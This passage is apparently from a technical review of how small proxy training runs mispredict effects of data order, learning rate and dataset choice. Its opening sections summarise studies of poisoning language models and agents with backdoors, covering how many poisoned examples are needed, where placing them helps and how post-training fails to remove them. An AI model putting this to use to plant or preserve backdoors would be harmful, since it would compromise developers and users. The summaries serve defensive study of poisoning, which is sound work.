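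Linear decay had little effect on poisoning when the poisoned examples were shuffled throughout training, but greatly weakened it when they came at the end, where the steps are smallest. If a 10,000-example run ends with 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals, those 200 examples fill the last 2% of the run. With linear decay to zero, the learning rate there averages 1% of its starting value. In a 1,000-example proxy, the same 200 examples would fill the last 20%, where the rate would average 10%.

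A tester could restore the 1% average by reducing the number of poisoned examples in proportion to the run's length, but the proxy would then contain only 10 of them. With this schedule, the proxy can match either the number of poisoned examples or the learning rate at which the model sees them, but not both. This mismatch didn't change the conclusion in these experiments, because placing the poisoned examples at the end largely failed at both run lengths. It could matter for a behaviour closer to the threshold.

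### Learning rate and the number of examples needed

When the data was shuffled, lower learning rates also raised the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets users scale the learning rate with a multiplier. They used 1,000 examples, processed one at a time, with the same switch from English to German. Cutting the multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. They found the same pattern in Llama.

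So a learning rate 16 times lower required 4.5 times as many poisoned examples. If only the summed learning rate over those examples mattered, it would have required 16 times as many, or 320. Using the summed rate would therefore overestimate how much a low learning rate protects the model, at least in this test. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so the relationship may differ elsewhere.

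The "near-constant number" in the paper's title therefore depends on similar learning rates. A short proxy run with a retuned, higher peak learning rate would probably need fewer poisoned examples than the full run, so it would overstate the risk.

### How later training weakens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also trained the 99% Pythia checkpoint on five poisoned batches, then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Over the same period, the model mostly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a reviewer who tried near-matches would have been less likely to find the backdoor.

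Three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches all produced backdoors that worked nearly every time, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so measuring only the early steps would have given the wrong ranking. Even 3,000 steps is only about 2% of Pythia's full training run, too few to show how much of a backdoor from the first quarter of pretraining would remain at the end.

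Training that directly contradicted the backdoor worked much better. The researchers trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, which they call "simulated alignment". This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found much greater persistence. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned and randomly placed, and then turned them into agents that operate a computer's command line. This clean post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They counted a test prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. In their most effective setup, the final success rates were:

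| Model size | Success after all post-training |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

A test on the smallest model would have badly underestimated the danger to the largest. Model size may not be the only cause of the difference. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest saw nearly seven times as many tokens per parameter as the largest.

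Stopping after pretraining would also have hidden the problem. The attack's success rate was low at that point because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test. In the largest model, it rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data was clean. It barely changed afterwards.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because Souly and colleagues' simulated alignment corrected the exact behaviour they had planted, while the later team's post-training taught general skills and safety without targeting the malicious command. A developer can write data that directly contradicts a backdoor only if they know what the backdoor does.

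### Rising amounts of poison in protein and genome models

Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, trained two 300-million-parameter models to generate protein sequences, with either a steady or a rising share of poisoned examples. Under the steady schedule, 1% of the training sequences were poisoned throughout. Under the rising schedule, only 0.1% of all training sequences were poisoned, and half of those came in the last 29% of training.

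The backdoor first worked in most attempts after about 5,000 to 12,500 poisoned examples under the uniform schedule, but after only 200 to 1,000 under the rising one. These counts alone are not strong evidence that late poison is more effective, because the uniform runs reached that point earlier in training, after 0.5 to 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 1.6 to 3.5 billion for the rising runs. Many of the uniform schedule's examples may have had little effect because the model had barely begun to learn when it saw them.

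Spacing also explains much of the difference. Each batch held 768 sequence blocks, so a uniform batch contained seven or eight poisoned ones. In the rising runs, a batch at this stage usually contained none and almost never more than one. The uniform runs needed roughly 650 to 1,600 batches with any poison, and the rising runs needed 200 to 1,000. Counted this way instead of by individual examples, the gap shrinks from a factor of 12 to 25 to a factor of about two or three, which fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion about separate gradient steps.

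The study can't show which schedule leaves the stronger backdoor in a finished model, because the attack's final success rate was between 94% and 100% in every poisoned run.

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, report pretraining results only for schedules in which poisoning rises during training. They point out that poison near the end leaves little clean training to dilute it, so other schedules may need more than their minimum doses.

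The one backdoor that failed had a trigger ending in a token that occurred about 31 million times in the training data, while the model was trained on only about 27,000 poisoned examples. These were apparently too few to override what normally follows that token. The same model did learn backdoors whose triggers ended in much rarer tokens.

### A theory of damage from poisoned pretraining data

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study general damage instead of backdoors. They measure the relative increase in perplexity, a number for how badly a model predicts text, on clean data. In their language models, this damage Δ followed an approximate power law in the poisoned share ε of the training data:

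Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The measured exponent a wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. A simple argument suggests that it should be 2. A small poisoned share ε moves the final parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the extra loss should be proportional to ε².

The proposed explanation involves two processes. As training time T grows, the part of the clean data's signal that the model has yet to learn shrinks as T^(−β), while the accumulated influence of the poison grows as T^γ. The damage then includes one term proportional to ε · T^(γ−β) and another proportional to ε² · T^(2γ). These are equal when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and at that point both scale as

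ε^(2β/(β+γ))

This exponent need not be a whole number. In the theory, it starts near 1 for both smaller and larger language models, then falls in the smaller ones and rises in the larger ones.

An exponent fitted to a small or short run could therefore give a poor forecast. Cutting the poisoned share from 1% to 0.01% reduces the damage 100-fold if the exponent a is 1, but 1,000-fold if it is 1.5.

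The link to real language models depends on several unproven assumptions, including that the run's length is close to the point where the two terms balance. The theory also assumes that the share of poisoned examples stays constant throughout training, so it doesn't predict the effect of placing them early or late.

### From poisoned examples to ordinary documents

The trade-off between recency and learning rate also appears with data that is less obviously tampered with. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models at OpenAI on data containing canaries, which are made-up records with secret codes. They measured how highly a model ranked the right code among all 10,000 four-digit possibilities. The score, called exposure, is

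exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

At a constant learning rate, exposure was 3.68 for canaries placed early in training, 8.74 for those in the middle and 13.29 (the maximum) for those placed late. These scores correspond to ranks of about 780, 23 and 1. With cosine decay, early and middle canaries had nearly equal exposure, at 8.76 and 8.16. So a test at a constant rate would have greatly underestimated what the model retained from early records under cosine decay.

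Canaries that appeared only twice left a detectable trace when other canaries appeared up to 64 times, but almost none when every canary appeared twice. Testing a few records in isolation can therefore underestimate their effect in the full dataset.

In longer pretraining runs, *Hubble* (2025) also found that models began to forget inserted passages once the insertions stopped, and that early insertions led to less memorisation than late ones. Forecasting which individual passages a large model will memorise is harder. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, cites a study that tried this with smaller and partly trained Pythia models and found the method insufficient.

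Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with ordinary documents in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training phase of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and inserted one document from each pair at random. The control was the original developers' released model, trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

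For previously unseen documents, a single insertion raised average log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token compared with leaving the document out. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 steps retained at most 21% of their peak effect at the end of training. The final effect still depended only weakly on when a document appeared, because under this schedule early documents had a larger initial effect but also more time to lose it, and the two nearly cancelled.

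A truncated proxy run would have missed this balance, because it would have measured the early documents' effect before it had faded. After the model's full post-training, 89% of the inserted documents' average effect remained.

The thresholds from the poisoning experiments apply less well to ordinary documents. Poisoned examples all teach the same unusual association, so 250 of them can reinforce one another. Ordinary documents mostly teach different things and compete with similar text elsewhere in the dataset. When Banaei and colleagues inserted the same scientific paper up to 32 times, its effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, without the sudden jump seen when a model learns a backdoor.

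Ordinary documents did have a shared effect, however. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also became more predictable, by 0.0421 nats per token, nearly twice the additional 0.0232 that inserted papers gained over their held-out partners. Much of the change therefore came from the inserted papers as a group, and a reviewer who measured only what the model retained from each document would have missed this shared effect.

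## When small runs rank datasets wrongly

Developers use small runs more often to choose between datasets than to choose the order of the data within one. Even if they shuffle every candidate dataset, the one that performs best can depend on the proxy run's learning rate. Training the proxy at a much lower rate largely solves this problem, but probably also removes most of the order effects a reviewer would want to find.

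### One configuration for every dataset

Data teams usually compare candidate datasets under identical settings, and a separate training team then tunes the large run to suit the winner. Wang and colleagues point out that the two teams have different goals. The first looks for the dataset that does best under one arbitrary configuration, while the developer needs the one that does best after tuning. If λ stands for the training settings and θ(D; λ) for the model that results from dataset D, the developer wants the D with the lowest value of

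min over λ of ℓ_val(θ(D; λ))

where ℓ_val is the loss on held-out text.

*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which describes a set of reference models for comparing datasets, defends the fixed configuration. If researchers tuned the settings separately for each dataset, one dataset might win only because they had tuned its settings more thoroughly. The paper concedes that a different training procedure could change the ranking. A fixed configuration makes sense for a public benchmark but is less useful to a developer who will tune the large run anyway.

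Wang and colleagues measured how often the usual protocol picks the wrong dataset, using 23 candidates:

- Ten mixtures drew on different sources from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, papers and other text.
- Three were existing web datasets, including one called DCLM.
- Six blended web text that a simple quality score had rated higher and lower.
- Four were versions of DCLM with stricter limits on repetition.

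The proxies had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the main target models were GPT2-Large, with 774 million, and Pythia-1B. For each dataset, the researchers tuned the target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay over a grid of 72 possible combinations. They went no higher than 1 billion parameters, which is understandable because the project took more than 20,000 training runs. All runs used a WSD schedule, and the learning rates below are peak rates.

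### Two rankings that changed with the learning rate

The clearest reversal involves two versions of DCLM. The original drops a document if more than 10% of its characters belong to repeated ten-word sequences. The stricter version lowers that limit to 3% and similarly lowers the limits for sequences of five to nine words.

Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each version at two similar learning rates, with three random seeds. At the lower rate, the original DCLM gave a lower loss on the Pile and better average accuracy on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures. Both rates were close to the best for this model, so a tester could reasonably have picked either. The researchers suspect that the more repetitive data works better with smaller learning rates.

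The problem also occurs when model size stays the same, as the six quality blends show. When the researchers trained Pythia-1B at a learning rate of 0.003, a blend of 70% higher-rated and 30% lower-rated text appeared best. After they tuned the rate for each blend, an even split did best, and the 70:30 blend's loss was more than 0.05 higher. At rates below 0.001, the ranking was correct. Blends with more high-rated text needed higher learning rates, so a test at a single high rate favoured them.

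### Gradient alignment and curvature

Wang and colleagues explain these reversals with a single step of gradient descent. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the held-out loss and H the Hessian of the held-out loss. One step at learning rate η changes the held-out loss by approximately

Δℓ_val ≈ −η (g_val · g) + ½η² (gᵀHg)

The product g_val · g measures alignment, or how much a step that helps on the training data also helps on the held-out text. The second term measures curvature. If the loss curves sharply upward along the step, a large step loses some of the benefit or even overshoots.

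Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 10, and dataset B has an alignment of 0.9 and a curvature of 6.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0087 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0375 | −0.0375 | Tie |
| 0.1 | −0.0500 | −0.0600 | B |

Dataset A has the better alignment and ranks higher when steps are small. Curvature matters more as the learning rate rises, and above 0.05 it reverses the ranking. With random batches, gradient noise adds to the curvature term, so noisier data can also do relatively worse at higher learning rates.

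The researchers also added up the alignment over the first 2,000 steps of real runs, because a one-step argument can't establish what happens over thousands of steps. They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. At low learning rates, the small and large models' alignment scores had a correlation above 0.98.

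The small model's alignment scores also predicted the datasets' ranking on the tuned large model, with a correlation of about 0.88 even at higher learning rates, where the correlation based on the small model's own loss fell below 0.4. The proxy runs therefore still contained useful information about the datasets that their losses no longer reflected well. Alignment describes plain gradient descent and these runs used AdamW, so the match is only approximate.

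### Training proxies at a very low learning rate

The remedy is to train every proxy at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Wang and colleagues recommend 0.000001 to 0.00001 for language models. The proxies learn much less at these rates, but their losses rank the datasets more accurately.

At ordinary learning rates of 0.0003 or 0.001, depending on the model, the rank correlation between the proxies' dataset rankings and those of the tuned GPT2-Large was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxy architectures. Between the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 proxy and the tuned Pythia-1B, the correlation exceeded 0.95.

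The paper gives the learning rate for that last comparison as 0.00001 in its introduction but 0.000001 in the caption of the accompanying plot. Both are in the recommended range, so the difference matters little for ranking datasets. It matters more for order effects, whose relative size changes tenfold between the two rates.

Rank correlations can make the remaining errors look smaller than they are. If the datasets' scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 means the proxy orders about 78% of pairs correctly, and 0.95 means about 90%. With 253 possible pairs of datasets, the number of wrongly ordered pairs falls from roughly 56 to 25. Many of these errors probably involve datasets that perform almost equally well.

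Lowering the proxy's learning rate can still have a large practical benefit. When developers tested only an ordinary-rate proxy's top few datasets on the large model, the best of them could give a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset overall. Low-rate proxies consistently reduced this gap.

Other settings mattered less. At low learning rates, the correlation stayed above 0.90 across batch sizes from 32 to 256 and weight decay from 0.001 to 1. It stayed above 0.85 when the researchers raised training tokens per parameter from 20 to 160, although that test covered only 14 datasets and used a 410-million-parameter target model.

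Proxies trained at a low learning rate could also stop early. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model reached a correlation above 0.95 after 3,000 of its roughly 11,000 steps. Stopping after 1,000 steps, halfway through warmup, gave worse rankings, but a shorter warmup largely fixed this. Stopping early works here because the first part of a shuffled dataset is representative of the rest, which isn't true of a curriculum.

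The learning rate can't be arbitrarily low, because rounding erases very small updates. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a parameter near 1 does not change if the update is much smaller than 0.0000001. The recommended rates are above that limit.

### The proof for random-feature models

Wang and colleagues prove a version of their result for a simple two-layer network. The first layer has m fixed random features. Only the second layer trains, starting from zero and using plain stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples. The network's output is linear in the trained parameters, which makes the model possible to analyse.

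The theorem compares two datasets whose best achievable held-out losses differ by Δ. If the network is wide enough and the number of steps T is large enough, training at a suitable rate η ranks them correctly on average. Apart from another upper limit that depends on width and batch size, the rate must satisfy

c₀/T ≤ η ≤ η_max

The proof shows that training brings each dataset's expected held-out loss to within Δ/3 of its best achievable value. The two losses then can't change places, because together the errors cover less than the gap between them. To get that close, the network has to fit its training data well. With batch size B and constants that don't depend on η, m, B or T, its expected training error is at most

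C₁/m + C₂(1 − ηλ₀)^T + C₃η/(Bm) + C₄e^(−C₅m)

The first term is the error from having only m features. The second is what the network has yet to learn after T steps, and the third is leftover noise from random batches. The fourth covers the small chance of drawing a poor set of features. A wide network makes the other three terms small, but the second is small only after enough training, so the learning rate can't be too low for the length of the run.

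This lower limit makes the theorem less relevant to the proxies that the researchers recommend. The theorem describes a network that takes small steps for long enough to learn nearly everything it can, but the 125-million-parameter model trains for only about 19,000 steps. At a rate of 0.000001, the learning rate summed over those steps is at most 0.019, compared with up to 5.7 at 0.0003. The researchers acknowledge that such low rates converge too slowly to be practical for training a complete model. The alignment measurements are therefore better evidence for the remedy than the proof is.

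The proof also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, which is untrue of ordinary text, where many words could come next. Finally, it assumes that every batch is drawn independently from the same distribution, so it does not cover curricula.

### Why low-rate proxies miss order effects

Wang and colleagues leave curricula to future work and do not discuss how their remedy affects data order. The following argument is an inference from their result and from the expansion in the section on image classifiers. In that expansion, if the learning rate is fixed, order first affects the parameters in the η² term.

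Lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.000001 makes the first-order effect of the data 300 times smaller and the effect of its order 300², or 90,000, times smaller. Order therefore matters about 300 times less relative to the rest of what the model learns from the data. Lowering the rate only to 0.00001 makes order matter about 30 times less. Low-rate proxies rank datasets well because they suppress second-order effects, but this also suppresses the effects of data order, which are all second-order or higher at a fixed learning rate.

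This calculation assumes that both runs have the same number of steps and use plain gradient descent at a constant rate. If one kind of data comes entirely before another, each late batch interacts with every early one, so the relative order effect grows with both the number of steps and the rate. In a proxy with a tenth as many steps, the effect would be another ten times smaller. A tester could in principle make up for the lower rate by training for 300 times as many steps, but the proxy would then need far more compute.

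The expansion is accurate only while the model has moved a short distance. The one-parameter example from the first section can be solved exactly, so we can use it to check longer runs. Suppose 5,000 batches pull the parameter towards 1 and 5,000 pull it towards 0.

| Learning rate | Result if the pull towards 1 comes first | Result if it comes last | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.173 | 0.777 | 78% |
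| 0.000001 | 0.00496 | 0.00499 | 0.5% |

The relative difference falls about 156-fold instead of 300-fold because the order effect at the higher learning rate is approaching its maximum. A proxy run at the lower rate would still show almost no effect of data order.

The optimizer timescale supports the same conclusion. With Wang and colleagues' weight decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, the first update would keep about 57% of its weight in AdamW's running average by the end of the 19,000-step run. At a learning rate of 0.000001, it would keep 99.8%, so early and late updates would count almost equally. Restoring the original timescale would take a weight decay of 30, which would mostly shrink the starting parameters because the updates are so small.

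When the learning rate decays, data order also has a first-order effect, because later data gets smaller steps. A proxy run at a low learning rate keeps this effect but loses most of the advantage of recency, since later batches barely overwrite earlier ones. The proxy could therefore favour the wrong order rather than show no difference.

Suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 and takes one step at a rate of 0.5, then another at 0.4. Batch A pulls the parameter towards 1 and batch B pulls it towards 0. Putting A first leaves the parameter at 0.3, and putting it last leaves it at 0.4. In a proxy run with both rates 100 times lower, putting A first gives 0.00498 and putting it last gives 0.004. A tester who relied on the proxy to maximize A's influence would therefore put A first, even though A has more influence in the full run when it comes last.

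Experimental evidence for this inference is limited. Wang and colleagues found that their results varied much less between random seeds at learning rates below 0.0001, and they list data order among the sources of randomness in training. But seeds also change the starting parameters, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of data order. Less variation also makes small differences easier to detect, so a careful tester might still find an order effect at a low learning rate, though its size would poorly predict the effect's size in the full run.

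In the folding experiment by Luo and colleagues, cutting the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.0001 didn't shrink the gap between the best and worst data orders as expected. The gap stayed at just under half a point. The measured gaps may be mostly noise, and any learning-rate decay would preserve some effect of data order. A better test would train on the same two data orders at several learning rates, down to 0.000001, from the same starting parameters.

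### How often small and large models agree

Despite these problems, small models trained on shuffled data at ordinary learning rates often rank datasets the same way larger models do. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models on ten data distributions, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and filtered web text. They measured whether the data that gave a small model a low loss also gave one to a 760-million-parameter model.

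A 57-million-parameter proxy agreed closely with the large model despite using 175 times less training compute. On some multiple-choice tests, the small models did no better than random guessing but still predicted which data would help the large model. This is possible because loss can improve slightly long before a model starts choosing the right answers.

The smallest proxies were less reliable. They had about 40 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the large model, and used 370 times less compute. They still agreed well with the large model on four of the six test datasets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. On individual test items, agreement was strong for most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but weaker for SQuAD.

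Choosing individual training documents was harder than ranking whole distributions. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select data for the large model, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. Every proxy they tried still did better than random selection.

These results conflict less with Wang and colleagues' than they appear to. Wikipedia and code documentation differ much more than two versions of DCLM do, so a small change in learning rate is less likely to reverse their ranking. Khaddaj's team didn't examine how tuning the large model separately for each dataset would change the result.

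*DataDecide* (2025) is a larger comparison under fixed settings, with 25 datasets and models of up to 1 billion parameters. Rankings from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted about 80% of pairwise comparisons at 1 billion. *DataDecide* calls this a strong baseline, but by the conversion above, it is close to the correlation of about 0.75 that Wang's team considers poor. Whether 80% is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do.

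How well small and large runs agree on rankings also depends on the measure. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on the same 55 mixtures of seven text sources. They compared each proxy's ranking of the mixtures with the ranking from a 510-million-parameter model trained for 50,000 steps. All proxy sizes predicted the larger model's ranking well when the measure was loss on ordinary web text.

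A stricter test required proxies to rank each pair of mixtures correctly on three average losses at once: one over the training sources, one over a set of question-answering tasks, and one over both together. The 70-million-parameter models did substantially worse on it, as did proxies with fewer than 6,000 training steps. The 70-million figure can be misleading, because the model had a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Nearly all its parameters stored information about individual tokens, leaving only 2.6 million for the rest of the network.

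Belenki and colleagues used 280-million-parameter proxies trained for 10,000 steps to choose data mixtures for 1-billion-parameter models trained for 200,000 steps. A 70-million-parameter proxy was enough for a rough answer. It led to an optimal mixture similar overall to that from a 280-million-parameter proxy trained for longer, although one source's share rose from 7% to 26% with the larger proxy.

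According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), many of these methods rely on the ranking of mixtures staying largely the same between the proxy and the main model. In *Olmix* (2026), rankings from proxies with more than 15 million parameters correlated strongly with those from 1-billion-parameter models. But *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the best mixture changed with model size. Larger models did better with more knowledge-rich text and smaller shares of maths and code.

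Maths and code may be especially difficult for small proxies. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that tiny proxies tend to be inaccurate on these tasks because they have had too little training. But a better measure can help. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh and colleagues (2026) developed one that ranks datasets using less than a hundredth of the compute the best alternative needs. It also had the strongest correlation with performance on six reasoning benchmarks for models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

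### Choosing a data schedule with small runs

Even if small runs rank static mixtures much as large runs do, they may not correctly predict when a large run should use each source. Some developers already use proxies for that decision. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the losses of small models throughout training to predict the best data mixture at several stages of a larger run. On a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, the changing mixture did better across 13 tasks than the static mixture from an earlier version of the method.

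This suggests that small runs can help with data schedules. But following the advice to lower the proxies' learning rate might make the predictions worse, because the proxies would learn more slowly and retain early and late data almost equally. The change can therefore help a method rank static mixtures more accurately but lead it to choose a worse data schedule.

Wang and colleagues regard low learning rates as a temporary fix and recommend that developers eventually optimise data and training settings together. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for a 300-million-parameter model. The team used short proxy runs to search jointly over the data mixture, the boundaries between training stages and the learning rates. The resulting plan had four stages, with peak learning rates falling from 0.0003 to 0.00004.

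Until joint searches become practical for larger models, a tester could use separate proxy runs to choose a dataset and its order. They could first compare datasets by training on shuffled data at a low learning rate. They could then compare different orders of the chosen data at a well-tuned ordinary learning rate, with the full decay and a matching optimizer timescale.

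## Order effects that appear only in larger models or later stages of learning

A proxy run can mislead a tester about data order even when its learning-rate schedule and optimizer timescale are right. Some order effects appear only in large enough models, and others depend on what the model has already learned. Most of the evidence comes from artificial set-ups with repeated documents or very small networks, so it shows that such failures can happen more clearly than it shows how common they are.

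### Recovering a document before it returns

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found an exception to catastrophic forgetting when a language model trains on documents in a fixed, repeating order.

The researchers cut news articles to 256 tokens and fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models on each article for ten gradient steps before moving to the next. They went through the articles five times in the same order. In one experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 articles, the loss on the first article rose during the second pass until about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. When the researchers reshuffled the other articles on every pass, the loss kept rising until the first article returned. The model never saw two articles in the same context, so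 it could not have learned their order by reading them together.

Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery and measure it as

recovery = (highest loss − loss just before return) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous visit)

In a version of the experiment with 25 articles, recovery rose sharply between the 160-million-parameter model and the 410-million-parameter one, and larger models generally recovered more. Models that started from random parameters also recovered, but less. When the researchers varied the depth and width of the 1-billion-parameter model, it needed at least 8 layers and a width of 512 for noticeable recovery. The standard model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048.

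They also measured the loss on each article just before the model trained on it again, averaged over the second to fifth passes:

| Model size | Fixed order | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

The fixed order did better at every size, and by a wider margin in the three larger models than in the smallest. This measure reflects how well prepared a model is for the next article, which is not the same as how good the model is at the end of training.

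The size threshold may be a threshold in how well the model fits each article. Longer articles weakened the recovery, but extra gradient steps restored it. Pretraining the model longer and training more of its layers also strengthened the recovery. A 160-million-parameter model might therefore show more recovery if it trained longer on each article. With only one step per article, the effect was absent at a learning rate of 0.001 and slight at 0.01, so a proxy of any size would probably miss it at the very low rates that suit dataset comparisons.

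### Why neighbouring documents become linked

Training on an article lowered the loss on the previous article in the sequence nearly as much as on the next one. This suggests that the model had come to represent neighbouring articles similarly, rather than learning a one-way rule about which article comes next.

Yang and colleagues reproduce the effect in a small mathematical model. Each article i is a data point xᵢ, which a slowly changing matrix P maps to a position Pxᵢ. A fast-changing vector w has to match that position. In the simplest version, the loss is

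ℓᵢ = ½ ‖Pxᵢ − w‖²

After training on article i, w is at Pxᵢ. The next step, on article i+1, moves Pxᵢ₊₁ part of the way towards w, and so towards Pxᵢ. Repeating the same order pulls the same neighbours together on every pass. Because the first article follows the last, the solutions gradually form a circle in a version with different targets for each article. Training on one article then leaves w close to the solution for the next. Reshuffling before every pass gives each article new neighbours, so no stable circle can form.

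The weights of the real 1-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. When reduced to three dimensions, its last layer followed a helix during training, with one turn per pass. But the small model doesn't explain why the effect is strongest in language models. Recovery in the small model also keeps growing over many passes, while in language models it peaks within two or three.

A follow-up presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?*, extends the finding to pretraining. The models trained for several steps on one class of text, then several on the next. They anticipated upcoming classes, even when predicting the next class required knowing the previous two, and anticipation was associated with lower training loss. The proposed cause is a pressure that aligns the gradients of neighbouring classes, so a training step that improves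 performance on one also improves it on the next. Training order also changed how closely related the classes appeared inside the model, a more lasting effect than a temporary dip in loss.

Ordinary pretraining shuffles its data and rarely repeats a sequence, so this mechanism has few chances to operate. A planned data schedule could create more. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, recovery still occurred under cosine decay and when 20 to 100 new documents came between repetitions of a fixed group of 20. However, LeDoux found an effect of repeated order in a two-layer transformer, so not all such effects require a large model.

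### How one example's influence can change sign

The influence of one training example on another is the change in the second example's loss when the first gets slightly more weight in training. Standard methods calculate it once, for the finished model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that this influence can peak or change sign as the model moves through stages of learning.

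One way to measure how one example influences another partway through training is to sample many parameter settings close to a checkpoint and record the loss on both examples at each. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, and giving one example more weight should lower the model's loss on the other.

Now suppose the model is moving from an old stage to a new one. Let π be the probability that it is in the new stage, and let Δᵢ and Δⱼ be the changes in average loss on examples i and j between the stages. Then

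Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within the stages + π(1 − π) ΔᵢΔⱼ

The last term is zero when the model is entirely in one stage and largest when π is one half. Suppose the covariance within each stage is 0.05, and the new stage lowers the loss on i by 1 but raises the loss on j by 0.5. Before and after the transition, the total is 0.05, so i helps j. Halfway through, it is 0.05 − 0.125, or −0.075, so i hurts j. The sign can also change permanently if the covariance within the new stage differs from that within the old one.

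The formula is standard probability, but the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, so it is uncertain whether real training resembles this picture of a model spread over two stages. Lee and colleagues name the gap between that learner and gradient descent as their main theoretical weakness.

### Dogs, cats and sparrows

Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight plants and animals. It learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then individual species such as dogs and cats.

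While the network is learning what animals have in common, extra weight on the dog example helps it learn about sparrows. Once it begins to separate mammals from birds, the same extra weight makes its predictions about sparrows worse. Retraining the network without the dog confirmed the pattern. When the dog was removed for only 100 epochs at a time, removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about cats the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The critical period for sparrows came earlier.

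The network's equations show why a short run can miss a stage. If a distinction has strength s in the data and the network starts with a small strength g₀ in that direction, it is half learned at about

t ≈ (τ / 2s) · ln(s / g₀)

where τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. A distinction half as strong takes nearly twice as long. Progress depends on the summed learning rate, so a rescaled proxy with the full run's peak could finish while the dog still helps with sparrows, whereas the full run would continue into the period in which the dog hurts.

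However, with enough training this network learns all eight objects exactly, with or without extra weight on the dog. The sign change is therefore a difference in how fast the network learns, and the final effect is close to zero. A proxy run stopped partway would be wrong about the final effect whether it found a positive or a negative one. Larger networks that can't fit everything may keep some of the difference, but the toy model can't show that.

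### Brackets and repeated phrases in language models

The language-model measurements come mainly from Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. Lee and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in the text (such as opening brackets, closing brackets and parts of words) and measured the average influence between groups at several checkpoints. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

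They also studied induction, in which a model predicts that a pair of tokens from earlier in the text will occur again. Parts of the network called induction heads do this. In a 14-million-parameter model with a checkpoint every 100 steps, the influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as the induction heads formed, while the influence between unrepeated tokens hardly changed.

The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from an intervention on a 3-million-parameter transformer. Lee and colleagues trained it for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. Without the intervention, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed or disrupted their formation. A window starting at step 2,000 barely changed when they formed, and later windows made them form earlier, in some cases at about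 step 5,000.
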